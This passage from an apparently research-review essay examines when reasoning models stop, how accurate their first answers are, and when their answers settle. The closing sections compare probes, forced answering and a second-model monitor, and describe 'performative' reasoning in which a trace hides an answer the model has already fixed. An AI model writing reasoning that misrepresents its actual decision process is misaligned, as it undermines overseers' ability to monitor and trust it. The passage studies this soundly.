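Shojaee and colleagues reply, in the appendix of a revised version, that the first wrong move comes early. The 8-disk solution has 255 moves, and the first error typically comes around move 40 (another passage gives move 50). The 10-disk solution has 1,023 moves, and the first error usually comes within the first 100. These early errors are strong evidence against shortening as the main cause, because a shortened list should be correct until it breaks off.

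The early errors also count against a simpler explanation, which is that long solutions give a model more chances to slip. Suppose each move is correct with a fixed probability p. A first error around move 45 implies a p of about 97.8%, and the chance of getting through the 31 moves of a 5-disk puzzle would be

$$0.978^{31}\approx 0.50$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time. A rough calculation suggests that each move gets less reliable as the puzzle grows. Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either, since DeepSeek-R1 failed at 8 disks at a temperature of zero, one disk sooner than with normal sampling.

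The reply doesn't establish why the traces were short. The model may have been unable to reason further, or it may have voluntarily stopped the trace, skipped the working and written the moves straight into its response. Skipping the working would also lead to early mistakes in a full-length wrong answer, and this explanation fits the data about as well as the first.

Lawsen's other experiment asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models can reproduce the general method, which is in many textbooks, but it is little evidence of whether they can carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the second ability.

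### Unsolvable puzzles and shorter requests

Lawsen's strongest objection to the paper concerns the first statement. The original River Crossing tests included puzzles with no solution, because a three-person boat can't take six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. A model that worked this out and stopped would have scored zero even though it was right. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

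In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and running each one ten times. The model reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where it also used the most tokens. The model didn't write less when it was failing on River Crossing, so the pattern in the third statement depends on the puzzle.

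The same team tested whether long outputs cause models to stop early. They split Tower of Hanoi into a series of requests, each asking only for the next few moves from the current position. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then fell. This is the best support from outside Apple for the third statement, and it counts against output length as the cause, since each reply was short. It isn't conclusive, because a model resuming mid-solution must first work out where it is in the plan, unlike a model writing the whole list.

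Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the fall in token use as a sign that the model recognises a puzzle it can't solve, but their token counts and success rates can't show this. In a variant where two copies of the model took turns, token use stayed high even when the pair failed, and the copies often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The researchers take this to mean that the copies considered the puzzle solvable. An explanation that fits both less and more writing is weak without a separate measure of what the model had computed.

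Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, provide a direct check on the fourth statement. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models up to 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi. No run hit the limit, and accuracy still collapsed. They stopped at 8 disks and ran each case once, so the study is weak evidence about where the collapse begins. They also justified their choice of sizes with a token formula that Lawsen no longer uses to describe what models do. But an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so it is unsurprising that no run was truncated, and a lack of budget is a poor explanation for failures at this size.

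### Would more reasoning have helped?

If models stop too soon, getting them to reason for longer should raise their scores. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested this with twelve models on puzzles that require finding a sequence of operations to turn one arrangement into another. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, and further training on traces of the ideal length added 0.9 points. Tools that did the exact computation helped far more, with accuracy of 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% without them.

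This favours the view that the models can't keep track of a long series of states, and that stopping early isn't the main problem. I put more weight on the training result than on the prompts, since a model may ignore a request for more reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 could not control the length of its traces. Guo and colleagues also chose their own cut-offs for deciding between the two views, and the models they tested include GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

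R1 doesn't always write less on problems it can't solve, either. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) gave it hard optimisation problems, such as choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The researchers read 100 traces from runs where R1 answered directly and didn't find the best solution. In 93 of them, it reached the token limit before settling on an answer. Whether a model stops early or keeps going seems to depend heavily on the type of problem, possibly because there is always another combination to try in these problems, whereas Tower of Hanoi has a well-known method that a model can start writing out at once.

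### Newer models

The models in the 2025 dispute are now old, so its numbers shouldn't be read as current limits. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and an abrupt drop beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They list ending the reasoning prematurely among the common failures, along with breaking rules and losing track of the state. The collapse in accuracy therefore isn't limited to the models of early 2025, although it doesn't by itself show that the models also wrote less.

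Two other papers found that token use kept rising as problems got larger. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three problems, including whether a path connects two points in a network, with 500 examples at each size. At every reasoning level, the model was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in line with problem size. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon dropped to chance. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports the same steady growth in token use for Gemini models on block-stacking plans.

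These results are consistent with the fall in reasoning tokens that Shojaee and colleagues measured, because that fall began where accuracy collapsed, and GPT-5.2's accuracy never collapsed. They also show that the rise in tokens before the fall now extends to problems on which the model would be guessing without reasoning. Testing whether GPT-5.2 shows the same fall would require puzzles too big for it to solve. Outsiders can count the hidden tokens of hosted models like GPT-5.2 but can't read them, so they couldn't tell from a fall in the count whether the model stopped before finishing, shortened its working or found a quicker method.

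### Underthinking

Wang and colleagues studied models that keep reasoning but switch between approaches without sticking to one. They tested two open-weight models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions. They used another language model to check whether phrases like "alternatively" marked a real change of approach, and to divide each response into "thoughts" where they did. On average, wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones, and the models switched thoughts 418% more often in them.

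That alone doesn't show that switching causes errors, since hard problems would produce more of both. So the team tested whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the right answer. Two models distilled from R1 received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and each gave a confidence rating that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

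The underthinking score measures how much text came after the first such thought. For a single wrong response it is

$$u=\frac{T-c}{T}$$

where T is the length of the response in tokens and c is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought counts as zero, and a model's score is the average of u over all its wrong responses. In the paper's example, the first correct thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, so u is 7,270/7,681, or about 0.95. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average was 65.0% for QwQ and 37.0% for R1.

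The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks. In the team's own check, the raters wrongly accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If that rate applied independently to each thought, a response with ten thoughts, all of them bad, would still have a probability of

$$1-0.818^{10}\approx 87\%$$

of containing one that the raters accepted. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true figure is likely lower, but the raters' mistakes alone could account for much of the result. Giving them the correct answer may also have made them generous.

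An intervention provides better evidence. The team lowered the scores of words like "alternatively" by 3 for the first 600 tokens of each thought, which makes such a word about 20 times less likely relative to other words. On AIME 2024, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. For R1, the number of switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. If premature switching caused many of R1's wrong answers, removing more than half of the switching words should have raised accuracy more. For R1 at least, frequent switching seems to be mostly a symptom of being stuck.

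*SmartSwitch* (2025) later used a threshold of 100 tokens to identify underthinking, and also found that it was more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers. These correlations leave open the same question about cause and effect.

### What makes a model close its trace

An informal analysis posted online in 2026 examined what makes Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open-weight model, likely to produce the end-of-thinking token on grade-school problems. The token's score stayed low through most of the trace and jumped when the model stated its answer. One layer near the end of the network supplied about 40% of the score.

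In a transplant experiment, the author took the sentence in which the model stated its correct answer and inserted it earlier in the same trace, after the point where the model would already give that answer if forced to respond. In 94% of traces, the end-of-thinking token became the most likely next token. When the sentence contained a different number, this happened in only 8%. The model therefore seems to stop when it has written an answer that matches one it has already computed.

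If this is right, the check tests whether the written answer matches the one computed internally, not whether it is correct. In the 17 × 24 example, a model that had wrongly computed 398 internally and then wrote "398" could pass the check and stop. But the analysis has not been peer reviewed. Its main results come from one small model on easy problems that it solved, though the author reports a similar mechanism in two larger models. The analysis also doesn't explain runs that end with "I give up", where there is no answer to match.

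Training determines when such a mechanism fires, and a penalty on length is an obvious way to make it fire too early. Suppose developers subtract a small amount λ for every token, so that an attempt of length $L_i$ earns 1 − λL_i if it is right and −λL_i if it is wrong. On a problem that the model never solves, the group comparison used to train R1 then gives attempt i a score of

$$A_i=-\frac{L_i-\operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)}$$

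Because λ cancels out, a small penalty pushes the model towards its shortest failures as strongly as a large one. With four wrong attempts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, the scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model would learn to give up quickly on problems beyond its ability, while still reasoning at length on those it can solve. Applying the penalty only to correct attempts avoids this, because all failures then receive the same reward. Wang and colleagues mention a similar training method by Arora and Zanette, which favours short traces that reach the right answer.

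This would produce the curve that Shojaee and colleagues found. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the curve also appeared in DeepSeek-R1, and the reward rules DeepSeek describes for that model include no length penalty.

Truncating attempts during training could have a similar effect even without a length penalty. An attempt that reaches the training token limit without an answer normally gets no reward. Suppose a problem's full solution doesn't fit within that limit. If seven of eight attempts work through it properly and get cut off, while the eighth guesses early and happens to be right, the guess scores about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so the update favours guessing. Leaving the truncated attempts out of the update removes the direct pressure against long work, but the model still learns only from attempts that were short enough to finish. These are predictions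 from the arithmetic. Researchers could test them by training the same model with and without a length penalty, or with different token limits, and comparing its traces on puzzles that are too hard for it.

Users can also change when a model stops by adjusting its effort setting. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, where raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. So at the low setting, the model was stopping before it had done all it could. However, *TuringSpace* found that more effort helped only some of the four models it tested this way. When a current model seems to have stopped early, rerunning the question at the highest effort is still a simple first check.

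## How accurate the first answer in a trace is

Ending a trace early does no harm if the model has already written the right answer and would have kept it. How often this happens depends largely on the accuracy of the first answer, which is the earliest complete answer to the question in the trace.

The first answer in a trace is different from the answer a model gives without reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 skip its reasoning by closing the trace immediately, and took the most common of 64 replies to each question. R1 got one of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right this way (3.3%), compared with 76.7% after normal reasoning. The first answer is also different from the first reasoning step, which is the part of the trace before the model moves on to another step or approach, and which may not contain an answer.

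A first answer usually comes after a lot of reasoning. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that a later version of R1 gave a right first answer in 89.6% of its runs on the same AIME problems. It wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before that answer and another 3,450 after it. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary, because most of it came before the first answer.

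It also doesn't rule out corrections before the first answer. If the model in the 17 × 24 example had changed 58 to 68 before adding up, its first answer would have been 408 instead of 398, and a study of first answers would have recorded no correction.

How far into a trace the first answer comes varies a good deal. Kang and colleagues reported averages between about 59% and 85% of the way through. Dang and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and found the first answer after 78% of the output on logic questions, but only 47% on AIME 2024 and 32% on AIME 2025. Some of those outputs ended in loops, which makes the first answer look earlier than it would in a normal run.

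### First and final answers in mathematics

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 runs from each of eight open-weight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They ran each model 32 times on each problem from AIME 2024 and 2025, four times on each problem from the AMC (an easier American competition), and once on each problem from two larger sets, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500.

To find the candidate answers, the team numbered the lines of each trace and gave it to another model, gpt-oss-120b. This model listed every line that stated an answer or was only a trivial step away from one. For example, if a problem asks for the remainder after dividing a number by 1,000, a line that gives the number itself counts. A separate program compared each candidate with the known solution, so the model didn't have to solve the problem. Four people then checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted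 about 94% of them.

People checked only the answers the extractor had found, so the check doesn't measure how many it missed. If the extractor missed a wrong first answer, a later and perhaps corrected answer would count as the first. A false extraction has the opposite effect, making the run seem to start with a wrong answer and then correct it. The team showed that two extracting models and two prompts placed the first answer at similar points in the traces. But with about 6% of extractions faulty, a difference of one or two percentage points between first and final accuracy isn't reliable.

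Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. They report that 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens came after the first answer, although the token counts in their appendix give roughly 15% to 41%.

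The results for Qwen3-8B, which had the largest average gain, show how much the benchmarks differ:

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 10,723 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7,492 | 3,326 |
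| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,522 | 2,345 |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |

Across all eight models, the gain on Olympiad Bench was between 3.4 and 8.6 points. On AIME 2024 the gain was at most 2.1 points, and the accuracy of one small distilled model fell by 1.2 points.

The "less than 2%" is a share of all reflections, including those that follow a right answer and so have nothing to correct. A trace also usually contains several reflections. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a wrong first answer has only a 2% chance of being corrected by the end of the trace.

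### What training changes

Training a smaller model on long traces full of repeated checks makes it more accurate. Kang and colleagues tested whether this is because the model learns to repair its mistakes. They took traces from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, and made six shortened versions of each, cut after the first through the sixth candidate answer. The model that had produced the trace then wrote a response to each version. This gave six training sets per source model, each with 28 million tokens. The set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions, and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

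The team trained two ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on these sets. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest traces gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest, although the longest traces covered half as many questions. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes after the first answer accounted for 0.3. With traces from R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 1.15 came from later changes, so the split depends on the source of the traces.

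Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the model several ways to solve the same problem. That is plausible, but this experiment provides little evidence about learning to fix wrong answers, because traces that keep restating a correct answer probably contain few fixes to learn from.

To address this, the team ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems, each with one trace containing a repair and one in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of repair traces from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Imitating repairs didn't teach either model to repair its own errors, at least with this amount of training.

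Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while later changes added 0.1 and 0.3. This may be due more to the usual reward, which treats all the tokens of an attempt alike, than to limits on what models can learn.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead split each training attempt at its candidate answers. It rewarded text that led to a right candidate and penalized text that led to a wrong one, even within the same trace. On AIME problems, this often raised the share of traces that recovered after a wrong candidate. The best version averaged 59.45% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.13% for the training method it built on. The improvement is small, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Still, the results suggest that training can improve a model's ability to correct a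 wrong answer.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

The difference between first and final accuracy is a net figure, which combines wrong answers that the model repaired with right answers that it spoiled. Let I be the share of runs whose first answer is right, D the share of those right answers that the model later spoils, and R the share of wrong first answers that it repairs. A run ends with a right answer if the first answer was right and survived, or if it was wrong and the model repaired it:

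$$\text{final accuracy}=I(1-D)+(1-I)R$$

The formula holds exactly for any set of runs that have both a first and a final answer. Subtracting I from both sides shows that revision raises accuracy only if (1 − I)R is larger than I·D, or

$$\frac{R}{D}>\frac{I}{1-I}$$

If 80% of first answers are right, revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils. If 95% are right, the share corrected has to be more than 19 times the share spoiled. A model with very accurate first answers can therefore lose accuracy by revising, even if it rarely spoils a right answer.

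Kang and colleagues report first and final accuracy but not D and R for whole runs. Their figures do set a minimum for R, because D can't be negative:

$$R\ge\frac{\text{final accuracy}-I}{1-I}$$

For Qwen3-8B's averages, this gives 3.5/18.8, or about 19%. If the extraction was accurate, the model repaired at least that share of its wrong first answers, far more than "less than 2%" suggests.

The minimum is about 2% on AIME 2024 but 67% on MATH-500. A wrong first answer to an easy problem is probably more often a slip that rechecking can fix, whereas on a hard problem the whole approach may be wrong. Extraction errors could also explain part of the gap. AIME answers are whole numbers, but many MATH-500 answers are expressions, so a correct first answer is more likely to be marked wrong by mistake and then appear to be corrected later.

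*REIN* (2026) reports counts for a method in which a model reviews a draft answer and may decline to answer. The method repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The repair rate was about 12 times the spoiling rate, well above the 3.3 times needed to improve on the drafts' accuracy, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.5%. A draft isn't quite the same as the first answer in a trace, and 262 of the final outputs gave no substantive answer. For a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one, the formula would need to count "no answer" as a third outcome.

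*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that later solutions spoil right answers more often than they repair wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, it reports that 15.5% of cases went from right to wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 79.1% stayed wrong. The paper treats such shares as the probabilities of spoiling and repairing an answer. But these shares leave out cases that were right both times, so 15.5% isn't D. The repair rate can still be calculated as 5.4/(5.4 + 79.1), or 6.4%.

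Calculating D requires the missing cases. If the paper's 61.1% accuracy for this model describes the same runs, then I is about 65% and D is about 10%, and the model lost roughly four points after its first answer. Kang and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same problems. Different definitions may explain some of this discrepancy, since Jiang and colleagues compare whole solutions and Kang and colleagues compare lines that state an answer. It is therefore unclear whether continuing after the first answer helps or hurts, even for one open-weight model on one test.

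### A task on which first answers are often wrong

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured I, D and R for eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and arrangements of letters stand for a word or phrase. In one, an M and an A inside a large E stand for "Maine". The initial answer here is the first candidate that the model clearly prefers and then examines. Runs in which the model states an answer and stops don't count, so the figures for each model cover only some of the puzzles.

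| Model | Runs covered | I | D | R | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 4.5% | 0% | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 257 | 10.5% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 173 | 42.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 202 | 50.0% | 5.9% | 22.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 322 | 52.5% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 55.3% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives

$$0.045\,(1-0)+0.955\times0.119\approx0.159$$

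The model's accuracy more than tripled, although it corrected only five of 42 wrong answers. The D of zero means very little, because the model had just two right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Even if it normally changed half of its right answers to wrong ones, it would keep both a quarter of the time.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the result is

$$0.422\,(1-0.041)+0.578\times0.040\approx0.428$$

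This model corrected four wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of one puzzle. One of the four corrections only replaced a Chinese phrase with a closely related form of it, and without that case the gain is zero. MiniMax M3 was nearly three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong answer, but it still gained slightly overall because almost 90% of its initial answers were wrong.

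These numbers don't show what the models can do with full reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", and Gemini 3.5 Flash with minimal effort. For both models, the researchers analysed explanations that the prompt had asked for, and Sol's averaged only about 105 characters. Which runs are counted can matter even more. Doubao 2.1 Pro scored 86.4% on the runs that counted and 41.2% on all 400 puzzles.

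As in mathematics, later text seldom changes whether the answer is right. The outcome stayed the same in 39 of Sol's 44 runs and in 166 of Gemini's 173. But in mathematics, the models' first answers were right 61.5% to 89.1% of the time on average, while most of the models in AhaPro started with a wrong answer more often than a right one. So when the outcome stays the same, the answer is usually right in mathematics but usually wrong for Sol.

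This difference makes sense because a model usually has to work through a calculation before it can answer a mathematics problem, but it can guess at a rebus immediately. It can check arithmetic by repeating it, but it can only judge whether its reading of a picture seems plausible. When Guo and colleagues added a description of the picture, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points in the three models they tested this way. Some of the errors therefore came from misreading the picture, and a model can't correct those by rereading its own text.

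### What a wrong start does to the rest of the trace

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied an earlier point in the trace, the end of the first reasoning step. They sampled 64 traces per AIME problem from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and kept the 38 problems that it solved in some traces but not others. They ended each trace at the point where the model first switched to another approach, then made it answer. The full trace ended with a right answer in 79.7% of cases when this forced answer was right, and in 39.7% when it was wrong.

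The gap was still 33 to 43 points among problems of similar difficulty, so it doesn't seem to arise only because hard problems make both a bad start and a wrong final answer more likely. A first step that yields a wrong answer may be unfinished rather than mistaken, and about four in ten traces that began this way still ended correctly.

To test whether errors in the first step cause wrong final answers, Liao and colleagues wrote the first step themselves. They took a correct solution from the model and removed the sentences that gave away the answer. In one version they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They put this text at the start of a new trace, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue. The 7-billion-parameter model got 94.8% right with the intact text and 28.5% with the altered one. Accuracy fell much less in larger models, from 100% to 85.8% in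 a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family and from 100% to 78.7% in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

A wrong number near the start can therefore cause a wrong final answer, especially in small models. The size of the effect depends on how researchers plant the error. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a separate set of faulty first steps, accuracy fell by at most 11.4% in eight open-weight models.

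A first guess may also affect the trace when the model never writes it down. Dang and colleagues measured the distance between the answers each model gave without reasoning and the answer it gave after reasoning. Traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where this distance was larger. This suggests an effect, but for numerical answers the distance is the plain difference between the numbers, so it tends to be larger for problems with large answers. Those problems may also take more work, which could explain the longer traces.

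They found stronger evidence by changing the guess itself. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on statements giving wrong answers to letter-counting questions for which its guesses had been close to its reasoned answer. Its outputs then averaged 455 tokens and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 356 tokens and 89.5% after training on unrelated wrong statements. For questions on which its guesses were far off, training on the correct answers shortened the outputs from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. At least in this model and on this simple task, a bad guess leads to more checking and more errors.

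In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written its first answer. The rest of the output became 31% to 53% shorter, and the number of AIME 2025 problems solved rose from 11 to 14 out of 30. They argue that the question keeps bringing back the model's guess. However, the model also needs the question to check its answer properly, so the shorter outputs don't prove that the guess caused the extra text.

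A model's earlier reasoning can also make it keep a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues restarted two Qwen models from points where they had detected a conflict with a wrong candidate answer, either with or without the earlier reasoning. Qwen 3.8 Max kept the wrong candidate in 47.7% of 44 cases with the earlier reasoning and 9.1% without it. Removing the reasoning raised the share of right answers only from 11.4% to 15.9%, because the model mostly switched to a different wrong answer.

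### Is checking a waste of tokens?

Checking after the first answer can improve accuracy even if first answers are usually right and later text rarely changes them. Kang and colleagues tested this by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer. They trained a small model to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer, and a program ended the trace when one appeared. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

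The share of wrong answers therefore rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, an increase of about a quarter. On MATH-500, where more than nine in ten first answers were right, it more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. When most first answers are right, checking can improve only a few runs, but those runs may be a large part of the remaining errors.

The team then added a second small model, which read only the question and predicted whether further checking might help. If so, the trace continued to the third candidate answer. With this addition, the method saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy on average. The loss reached 5.0 points on AIME 2025.

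Wrong answers can't be identified in advance, so catching a few errors means checking many correct answers too. A high rate of confirmation is therefore expected when most answers are right, and isn't evidence of waste. It also doesn't show that the checking is careful, because Kang and colleagues counted a repeated wrong answer as a confirmation.

Models trained on traces with more checks gave more accurate first answers, so removing checks from training traces to save tokens may make first answers less accurate.

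Some of the checking does look excessive. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, although its first answers were far more accurate on MATH-500. Cutting some of that repetition makes sense, but stopping at the first written answer is crude, because the model may not have reached its settling point, after which forced answers no longer change. Kang and colleagues adjusted how readily their two small models ended a trace, and could save 12.0% of the tokens with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy, or 40.7% with a loss of about eight.

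## When the model has settled on its answer

A model can often give its final answer well before it has written any answer in the trace. A reader can't see this, so researchers interrupt the model or examine its internal state. They can then estimate roughly how much of a trace comes after the answer is fixed. It is harder to establish whether that later text is still reasoning.

### Three ways to find an answer midway

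In forced answering, the researcher keeps the trace up to step i, deletes the rest, inserts the end-of-thinking token and adds the opening words of a reply, such as "The final answer is", for the model to complete. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can also compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, which gives a confidence as well as an answer. Doing this before the first step and after each of the n steps gives a series of forced answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning and $A_n$ is the answer after the whole trace. Each interruption uses a copy of the trace, so it doesn't affect the original run.

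A probe doesn't interrupt the model. At every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the coming answer from them. To train it, the researcher collects many finished runs and gives the probe the activations up to a random point in each trace, with the run's final answer as the label. An attention probe also learns which tokens to give weight to. With activations $h_1,\dots,h_T$ up to the cut, it computes, in simplified form,

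$$w_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}},\qquad P(\text{answer})=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(W\sum_t w_t h_t\Big)$$

Training sets q, which picks out the informative tokens, and W, which turns their weighted average into a probability for each answer.

A monitor is a second language model that reads only the question and the text of the trace up to step i, and predicts which answer the first model will choose. It makes no prediction if the text doesn't yet favour one answer.

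Depending on the method and how often a researcher applies it, the result can show that an answer is elicitable, stable or written. An answer is elicitable at a given point in the trace if the model gives it when forced to answer there. It is stable if the model also gives it at every later point, and written once it appears in the trace. In the 17 × 24 example, a model forced to answer after "17 × 20 = 340" might give 408. After the slip "17 × 4 = 58" it would probably give 398, and after the correction to 68 it would give 408 again, there and at every later point. In that case, 408 is elicitable after the first calculation, stable from the correction on, and written only in the last line.

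The settling point is the start of the stable stretch:

$$s=\min\{\,i : A_i=A_{i+1}=\dots=A_n\,\}$$

Nobody can identify s while the trace is still running, because it depends on all the forced answers that come later.

Probes require access to the model's activations, and forced answering requires the raw trace and a way to insert a token into it. Companies that return only summaries of the reasoning provide none of these, so the evidence again comes from open-weight models.

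### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared the three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, using two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told not to solve the questions itself. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux and applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond.

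The best attention probe predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time, so the information isn't readable at every token. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, about chance, which suggests that the best probe was reading something already present in R1 rather than working out the answers itself.

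On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. By this standard, much of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux was performative, while most of R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond was genuine.

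To put a number on this, the team fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace and compared the slopes. With P(x) for the probe's accuracy at relative position x and M(x) for the monitor's, the measure is

$$g=\text{average of }\left|P'(x)-M'(x)\right|$$

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
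| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the monitor improves faster than the probe throughout, g is the amount by which the gap between them narrows. R1's 0.417 would then mean that the monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe between the start and the end of the trace. But g doesn't measure a gap that stays the same. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, g would be zero, even though the text would be concealing the answer. The 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore has to be read together with the accuracy curves, which start close together.

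The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU-Redux. Its probe transferred poorly, with an average accuracy of 50.7% on the harder set, but forced answering, which needs no training, gives nearly the same result. The phrase "genuine reasoning on hard questions" therefore describes R1 well but gpt-oss-120b only partly.

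One of R1's traces illustrates the performative case. The question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, and that probability never moved. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. The team ran the same analysis on four smaller models distilled from R1, and their answers on MMLU-Redux became predictable later than R1's. Average probe accuracy fell from 88.0% for R1 to 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because small models have to work out answers that large ones can recall. Some of the difference may come from the probes, though, because their training was unstable for two of the distilled models, and most layers' probes failed in one of them.

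### Do "wait" moments reflect real doubt?

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the places where a model went back on a step, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. If these turns were only for show, they should be just as common when the model is certain throughout. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. These traces contained 0.020 turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

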